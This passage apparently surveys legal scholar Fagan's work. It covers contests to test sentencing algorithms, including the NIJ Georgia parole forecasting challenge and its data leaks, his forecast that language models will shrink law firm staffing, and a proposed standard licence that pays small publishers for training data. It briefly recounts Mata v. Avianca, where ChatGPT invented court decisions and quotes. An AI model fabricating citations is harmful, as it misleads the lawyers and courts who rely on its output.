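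If 100 defendants each test one trait with no predictive value against the same lockbox of withheld data at a 5 percent threshold, about five will succeed by luck. Dividing the records again for each defendant avoids this but soon leaves parts too small to be useful. Fagan and Levmore consider binding each defendant's lawyer to secrecy, which would stop defendants from learning from one another's tests but wouldn't prevent lucky wins. They also consider testing on future data, with courts imposing long sentences at first and reducing many of them later. This would do little for someone who deserves one year in prison if the data take three years to arrive. Fagan and Levmore don't claim to know which option is best.

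### Admissions and hiring

A rejected university applicant could also offer a rival algorithm. Suppose the university wants only students who will get high grades. The applicant notices that several successful students worked at a car wash during high school, as she did, and proposes adding that variable. Fagan and Levmore would keep the test data from her, partly for her own benefit, because if car-wash work predicts grades in records she hasn't seen, the university has a good reason to believe her.

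Real universities also want future donors, better sports teams and a diverse class, and they may be unable or unwilling to explain how they weigh these goals. Without a stated goal, rival algorithms can't be scored against each other. Fagan and Levmore conclude that retrofitting is harder to fault here, because nobody can show that it produces a worse class. One could equally conclude that a contest between algorithms is of little use. They suggest that a university might let a winning algorithm fill 60 percent of its places on academic grounds and have people choose the rest. They expect interest groups to fight over the percentage and some universities to respond by keeping it secret.

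The main problem in hiring is that employers have little data. A faculty might notice that its two most successful recent hires both went to Columbia, were 30 when they arrived and spent last summer in France. Two hires are too few to split into one group for building a model and another for testing it. Fagan and Levmore think a decent theory and an observation or two will usually serve an employer better than a contest between algorithms.

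They compare this to choosing a restaurant for a birthday dinner after a bad meal at one place on Tuesday and a delicious one at another on Wednesday. Returning to the second restaurant is sensible, even though a single meal has no statistical significance, but concluding that restaurants are bad on Tuesdays would be silly. Algorithms have more to offer when an employer values something countable, such as patents or citations, and can draw on records from across the country.

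### Difficulties and replies

Fagan and Levmore acknowledge several difficulties with their proposal, and some of their replies are stronger than others.

| Difficulty | Fagan and Levmore's reply |
|---|---|
| Success is hard to define, because some crimes do far more harm than others. | They have no full solution. A state can start with a measure such as felonies within five years and refine it, and sentencing guidelines already rank crimes by seriousness. |
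| Samples are small. Of the people Wisconsin released in 2011 after more than five years in prison, only 111 reoffended within three years. | States can pool their data, though people in different states may behave differently. A good theory also reduces the number of variables to test. |
| Nobody knows what people who stayed in prison would have done if released. | Analysts have to fill the gap with theory and assumptions, and judges should ask how credible these are. |
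| A defendant can find reoffenders in news reports, guess that some are in the lockbox, and fit his algorithm to them. | The state can withhold a larger share of the data. |

The missing outcomes seem the most serious of these problems, and they affect the bail simulation too. The lockbox also lacks these outcomes, so an algorithm can win the contest and still be wrong about the kind of person judges never release. Fagan and Levmore call algorithms "synthetic" when their builders fill such gaps with assumptions, for instance that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same recorded traits. They concede that good hypotheses matter more than large data sets for these algorithms.

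### A public contest on Georgia parolees

The closest real trial of the public contest seems to be one in which the National Institute of Justice (2021), the research arm of the U.S. Department of Justice, offered $723,000 for forecasts of which parolees in Georgia would be arrested again. The institute announced the results in July 2021. The contest was a research exercise, so no defendant's sentence depended on it. In 2017 the institute had offered $1.2 million for forecasts of crime in Portland, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

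*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes a National Institute of Justice contest to predict rearrests. The institute used the records of 25,835 people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. It gave contestants the outcomes for a random 70 percent and withheld those of the other 7,807 people. Contestants estimated each person's probability of rearrest in the first, second and third years after release, and the institute scored between 54 and 57 entries in each round. It measured accuracy by averaging the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25.

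For men in the first year, the best entry had an error score of 0.190, about 10 percent lower than the 0.210 scored by a simple table of average rearrest rates by race, gender and age. The weakest prizewinner outside the student category scored 0.192, so the choice among the leading models made little difference.

The gain over the best simple table was larger for men in the second year, at about 17 percent, but there is reason to distrust it. For the later rounds, the institute added variables such as employment and drug tests to the test records. It had averaged these over all three years, so some contained information about later events. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) reports that a winning team from the software company SAS could use such variables to identify a significant number of rearrests outright. The team advised against using any of the contest's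 models, and six of the other 25 winning papers also questioned the results. A lockbox can't catch this kind of error, because the withheld records contain the same information.

The contest also shows how much the definition of success matters. The institute penalised models that wrongly classed Black and white parolees as likely reoffenders at different rates, but it counted reoffending as "likely" only when the forecast was 50 percent or more. Many models rarely gave forecasts that high, so they made few such errors about either group and the penalty had little effect. Jegede and colleagues also object to measuring reoffending by arrests, which partly reflect whom the police choose to watch. Parolees under stricter supervision meet officers more often and so have more chances to be caught. The institute also counted an arrest for trespass the same as one for assault.

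The institute merged small geographic areas and removed racial groups with few members, mainly to protect privacy. This would also make it harder to cheat by identifying people from news reports. But removing the smaller groups left only Black and white parolees in the data, so the contest couldn't test how well the models work for anyone else.

Fagan and Levmore had warned that measuring success would be difficult, so these problems don't refute their proposal. But the institute randomly split records from the same years, which can't show whether a model will still work when conditions change. In their finance example, Fagan and Levmore build a model on data from 2010 to 2013 and test it on data from 2014 and 2015. A sentencing contest should probably also withhold the latest years for testing.

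### How much the state should disclose

Fagan and Levmore conclude that demands for full algorithmic transparency are misguided. Their argument is a good reason to withhold the test data but a weaker reason to keep a finished algorithm secret. A defendant who knows how the state's algorithm weighs each factor still can't fit his own algorithm to test data he hasn't seen. Disclosing the algorithm might help some people adjust their behaviour to improve their scores, but COMPAS depends largely on criminal history, which nobody can change.

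Contest organizers can also be open about the results. The National Institute of Justice required winners to submit papers describing their models, and it published those papers. Circo and Wheeler (2025) later provided an open-source version of their winning entry in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*.

In sentencing, the case for disclosure is strong. Winning a contest shows that an algorithm is accurate on average, but a defendant may also want to know whether it gives too much weight to his sex or to a proxy for his race. In Loomis's case, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) adds that policymakers and the public can't trust a forecast without an explanation, and that the Georgia contest did not emphasize explanations.

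Requiring a model that people can understand might reduce accuracy only slightly. Abrahamson cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes a disagreement on this point between Berk and Bleich, who see substantial gains in accuracy from complex methods, and Tollenaar and van der Heijden, who see no real advantage over simpler statistics.

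Fagan and Levmore set ethical and constitutional questions aside because courts had so far accepted the use of such data. This leaves out much of what Loomis argued, which the courts hadn't settled when Fagan and Levmore wrote. They note that the Iowa Supreme Court rejected two due process challenges to risk tools on procedural grounds in 2018, and that a federal court in Wisconsin held in 2020 that the Loomis ruling doesn't bar an equal protection claim against COMPAS, which Loomis himself hadn't made. According to *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), judges, probation officers and parole boards increasingly use machine learning in sentencing and parole decisions.

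## Language models, the legal profession and access to training data

Language models can write the letters, contracts and briefs that clients pay lawyers for, so they could change how many lawyers there are and who employs them. In *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2025), Fagan predicts fewer lawyers and larger firms. He posted the article as a preprint in 2024, and nearly all its evidence comes from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model.

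### From average documents to larger firms

Fagan begins his forecast with the example of asking a language model how to build a birdhouse. The model draws on perhaps 1,000 articles and returns something like the average one, which protects the reader from bad instructions that any single article might contain. Fagan thinks this method suits law because lawyers also build new documents out of old ones, and few clients need originality in, for example, a letter explaining why their case belongs in federal court.

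Fagan cites as support *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York lawyer relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He says the citations were fake but the legal statements around them were mostly accurate, because legal rules appear often in the training data while any one case name is rare. That may be true in general, but the case is a poor example. The judge wrote that the invented decisions contained "bogus quotes" and called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish".

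If a language model returns an average of its training data, a firm with better documents should get a better model. Fagan sorts the data into three levels. Everyone can use the public web. Industry data, such as the annotated cases in Lexis and Westlaw, costs a solo lawyer only about $100 a month, so it gives few firms an edge. Firm data is private and includes documents such as a small firm's several hundred confidential severance agreements. But a firm with two partners has too little work to justify a model, and a large firm struggles to keep its documents secret because it files its briefs in public and its lawyers change jobs. Fagan therefore expects advantages in data to fade, fastest in litigation.

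A firm may not need excellent documents to train its model. Fagan imagines a firm that has only mediocre asylum letters. It has its model generate 1,000 new ones and hires an excellent lawyer to grade them, and the model learns to write more like the letters she approves. This is closer than the birdhouse example to how developers now train models, and it means the output can be better than the average input.

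A model that saves one percent of a lawyer's time is worth $2,000 a year to a solo lawyer whose labour costs $200,000, but $2 million to a firm with 1,000 associates who each cost the same. Large firms therefore have more reason to invest, though Fagan doubts that most would build their own models. If three firms could each build one for $4 million, an outside company could build a single model at the same cost, sell it to each firm for $1.5 million and make $500,000. He thinks the best economic reason for building in-house would be a merger that gave one firm the work of all three.

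Language models could also make law firm mergers more attractive. Clients now tend to follow a partner who changes firms, because the partner knows their business. Fagan expects much of that knowledge to move into the firm's model, which learns from the partner's corrections. A partner who left would take her judgment and client rapport but not the model, so a firm buying another could be more confident that the clients would stay.

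This step depends on firms having different models, yet Fagan also expects good models to become cheap and widespread. If every firm rents much the same model, only the stored record of a client's affairs ties the client to the firm, and the client may own that record. Fagan says in a footnote that a client could keep the core data itself. Its outside lawyers might then have less hold over the client than they do today.

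Early experience suggests that firms can get private tools without building them. In November 2022, the law firm Allen & Overy began testing a system from Harvey, an OpenAI-backed company. About 3,500 of its lawyers asked 40,000 questions over several months, which is light use at roughly 11 each. Fagan (2026) reports in a later article, *Training Data Governance*, that Harvey keeps each firm's knowledge within closed technical and contractual boundaries. This could tie clients to firms as he predicted, but with an outside company supplying the model.

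### The estimate of 300 to 400 associates

According to an estimate in the abstract of the article on lawyers, a 10 percent rise in productivity would lead an average-sized "Big Law" firm to cut 300 to 400 associates and save $60 million to $120 million. The savings work out to $200,000 to $300,000 per associate, which is reasonable, but the number of associates doesn't match the calculation in the body of the article.

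There, Fagan considers the five largest American firms. He says each has 3,000 to 4,000 lawyers, including 2,000 to 3,000 associates paid an average of $300,000. Ten percent of the associates would be 200 to 300 people, earning $60 million to $90 million in total. The abstract's figure of 300 to 400 is 10 percent of all the lawyers, including partners. Even 200 to 300 may be slightly high, because Fagan also says that associates make up about 60 percent of the lawyers, which would be 1,800 to 2,400 associates per firm.

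The arithmetic is also slightly off. If associates produce 10 percent more per hour, a fixed amount of work takes 9.1 percent fewer hours, not 10 percent fewer. A firm would have to start with 3,300 to 4,400 associates to lose 300 to 400. Starting from Fagan's 2,000 to 3,000, it would lose about 180 to 270 and save $55 million to $82 million.

The assumption that the amount of work stays fixed matters much more. Fagan drops it in his own example of a solo lawyer who uses a model to serve 42 clients instead of 40. If a firm with 2,500 associates becomes 10 percent more productive and passes the whole saving on to its clients, it then needs 2,500 × 1.1^(e − 1) associates, where e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage increase in the work clients buy when the price falls by one percent.

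| Elasticity of demand | Associates needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | 2,273 | −227 |
| 0.5 | 2,384 | −116 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2,622 | +122 |

Lower prices would probably increase demand most among people who now go without a lawyer, but they aren't clients of the five largest firms. Cheaper advice won't lead a company to pursue more mergers, though the company might ask for a more thorough review. Job losses therefore seem more likely at the largest firms than across the whole profession, at least from a productivity gain of this size.

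The savings Fagan describes also depend on how firms charge. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when work takes fewer hours, unless it raises its rates or switches to fixed fees.

### The work that lawyers keep

Fagan estimates how much work will remain for lawyers by using Judge Benjamin Cardozo's description of his own cases in a 1921 lecture. In most of Cardozo's cases, the law and the result were plain, and Fagan expects AI to handle such cases alone. In a smaller group, the law was settled but hard to apply, as when a court must decide whether directors breached their duties. Fagan thinks AI will often handle these alone too. He would therefore give machines more responsibility for applying standards than he and Levmore did in 2019, though he repeats in a footnote that models may struggle where conditions change.

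In a very few cases, judges had to make new law. Fagan expects lawyers to keep working on such cases, with AI helping them, because the decisions create winners and losers and people haven't handed political choices to machines. He thinks judges will want to hear from someone who can empathise with those affected.

This argument is about who has the authority to decide, so better models wouldn't defeat it. But it applies to few legal jobs, and Fagan writes that "we are very likely facing the end of a large number of lawyers". Part of his evidence that novel disputes are rare is that under 5 percent of federal cases go to trial. The trial rate is a poor measure of novelty, because a judge can decide a new legal question without a trial and a jury can hear a routine car accident case.

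Fagan's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from LegalBench, a set of 162 legal tasks. GPT-4 reached the right result in 82.2 percent of the tasks that involved applying a rule, but identified the correct citation only 59.2 percent of the time. Fagan expected specialised tools to improve on this fairly soon. He also cited a 2023 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that models would stop inventing things within one or two years.

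Invented citations were still a problem in September 2025, when Fox (2025) wrote in *Will AI Make Lawyers Richer or Put Them Out of Work?* that many lawyers and judges had embarrassed themselves with them. Plaintiff Magazine's *A guide for lawyers to understanding how LLMs work* tells lawyers to check every citation personally, even those from Lexis and Westlaw tools. Checking takes up some of the time a model saves. Still, GPT-4 is now an old model, and software can check whether a cited case exists much more easily than it can judge an argument. Invented citations therefore seem unlikely to hold back the technology for long.

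Other obstacles may last longer. Curl, a Harvard law student writing with the researchers behind *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that better models will automatically make legal services cheaper. Licensing rules restrict who may sell legal advice, and each side in a lawsuit may use the time it saves to file more documents, which the other side must answer. If so, productivity could rise without firms needing fewer associates. The best test of Fagan's forecast would be to compare hiring at firms that use these tools heavily with hiring at similar firms that don't.

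### Paying small publishers to stay open

Developers train language models on text that other people publish, and the models may be reducing the reward for publishing it. When an AI summary appears above Google's search results, users are about half as likely to click through to a website. In 2025, the head of the internet company Cloudflare said that Google crawled 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher, up from two a decade earlier, while OpenAI crawled 1,500 and Anthropic 60,000.

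Many publishers have responded by blocking crawlers or putting up paywalls. Fagan (2025), in *When Fair Use Fails*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that valuable material could therefore disappear from training data even if the law allows developers to copy it. Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, doesn't oblige anyone to keep a website open. Fagan proposes a standard licence that would apply only if three conditions hold:

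- The material is demonstrably valuable for training.
- The publisher is economically marginal, so it would probably restrict or withdraw the material without payment.
- Voluntary licensing has failed because deals cost too much to negotiate or one side has too little bargaining power.

*The New York Times* would not qualify. It has blocked AI crawlers and sued OpenAI, but it has the resources to negotiate, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon. Fagan contrasts it with Gearspace, a forum where audio engineers have discussed recording equipment for decades. Gearspace is stable for now, but it has few other sources of income, and its posts would be hard to replace.

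Suppose, using invented figures, that a similar forum costs $200,000 a year to run. Advertising brings in $170,000 because AI answers have replaced many visits, while a paywall would bring in $205,000. The owner would lose $30,000 by keeping the forum open and make $5,000 by adding the paywall, so it would take $35,000 in licence fees to keep the forum open. Seven developers would each pay up to $8,000 for the posts, but negotiating a separate contract with each would cost $10,000, so nobody makes a deal. A standard licence at $5,000, with almost no paperwork, would raise the $35,000. A $4,000 licence would raise too little to prevent the paywall, and no developer would pay $9,000.

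The owner could also opt out of the scheme, for example to accept one developer's offer of $60,000 for exclusive access. Fagan thus intends the licence fee as a minimum that publishers can choose to take, and he would base it on the cost of keeping a marginal publisher open.

It is less clear why developers would pay. Fagan wants to leave fair use alone, so a developer might be able to copy the open forum for free, and each of the seven developers would prefer that the other six pay to keep it running. The scheme probably needs either a legal duty to pay or a reliable way for the forum to block developers who haven't paid. Even then, the fee would go to the forum's owner, not to the volunteers who write the posts. If fewer people visit, there may be fewer volunteers, even if the owner has plenty of money.

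### Music licensing and the case against compulsion

Fagan takes the idea of a fallback licence from music. Under American law, once a songwriter has released a song on record, anyone may record another version without the songwriter's permission by paying a set royalty. Organisations such as ASCAP also sell blanket licences to perform large catalogues of songs, so a radio station doesn't have to negotiate with each songwriter. Fagan would keep the standard terms and the pooling but let publishers leave.

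Fagan also considers a universal scheme with no opt-out. It would keep more material available, and officials wouldn't need to decide which publishers were at risk. He tentatively rejects it because creators would lose control of their work and a badly chosen price could discourage them from producing distinctive work. It would also disrupt markets in which publishers and developers already make deals. An opt-out limits the harm from a price that is too low, because publishers can refuse it. He would consider extending his licence to stronger publishers if enough of them closed their sites to cause a sustained, measurable loss of critical material.

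Deciding who qualifies could be difficult. Fagan would look for observable signs of risk, such as withdrawn material and changes in access policies, but a healthy publisher could create those signs by blocking crawlers for a few months. He accepts that the scheme shouldn't go ahead if officials can't classify publishers and set prices efficiently. To save on administration, he suggests distributing some of the money by lottery. A lottery might keep many small contributors interested, but a forum needs a steadier income to pay its monthly bills.

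Sag, a copyright scholar, thinks the ASCAP model doesn't transfer to language models for technical and economic reasons. One difference is that a radio station can list the songs it played, but nobody can easily say how much one forum post contributed to a model's answer. Fagan avoids this problem by basing the price on the publisher's costs, which makes the payment more like a subsidy than a royalty.

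### Objections and the fair use rulings

Rights holders dispute that the market has failed. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* points to a fast-growing market in which publishers, record labels and film studios already license their work for training. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argues that developers put speed ahead of complying with copyright law and then claimed that licensing everything they needed was impossible. Fagan largely agrees about big publishers, so he excludes them, but their deals don't show that a small forum could get a deal.

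In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) treat the issue as one of fairness and ask whether creators will share in the value that models produce from their work. On that view, *The New York Times* may deserve payment as much as Gearspace does. Fagan instead asks whether payment would keep useful material available, so he would pay nothing to a creator who would have published anyway.

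Many developers object to paying for training at all. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued in June 2026 that regulation should target what AI systems produce, not what developers train them on. beSpacific reports that Digital Content Next, a publishers' group, has rejected Google's opt-out approach, arguing that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime". This objection is weaker against Fagan's opt-out, because his scheme would pay publishers that do nothing. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, complains that Washington has adopted the industry's argument and expects publishers to finance America's AI race.

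Developers might also worry that Fagan's licence would weaken their fair use defence. Courts consider whether copying harms the actual or potential market for a work, and an official licence could be evidence that a market for training data exists. The main rulings so far, by two federal judges in California in June 2025, give developers some reassurance. Both cases concerned the use of books to train language models, and both judges declined to count lost licence fees for training as a harm.

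In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, which the AI Governance Handbook's *Copyright & IP* (2026) describes as the largest copyright settlement in American history. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He differed from Alsup mainly in his reasoning, though some accounts, including beSpacific's, say that he reached the opposite conclusion. Chhabria found that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, and suggested that others might win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market.

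JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) cautions that neither ruling protects developers who obtain works unlawfully, and that authors can still bring claims about market harm. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware had also rejected the fair use defence of a company that used Westlaw's notes to train a rival legal research tool. That tool wasn't a generative model, so the decision may have little bearing on chatbots, but it matters to anyone hoping to build a legal model from commercial databases.

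If courts keep treating training as fair use, Fagan's question about access will remain, but developers will have little legal reason to pay. If courts start to favour authors, small publishers will gain a right to payment, but most can't afford to negotiate over it or enforce it. Fagan designed his scheme for a system in which training is fair use, though it would probably work better if courts favoured authors.

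### Current projects

Fagan's current work, according to South Texas College of Law Houston, covers training data governance, transparency in clinical-trial and health-related data, and AI containment and resource cutoff. *Training Data Governance* appeared in the *NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law* in 2026. The school also lists forthcoming publications in the *Notre Dame Journal of Emerging Technologies* and the *Washington University Law & Policy Review*.
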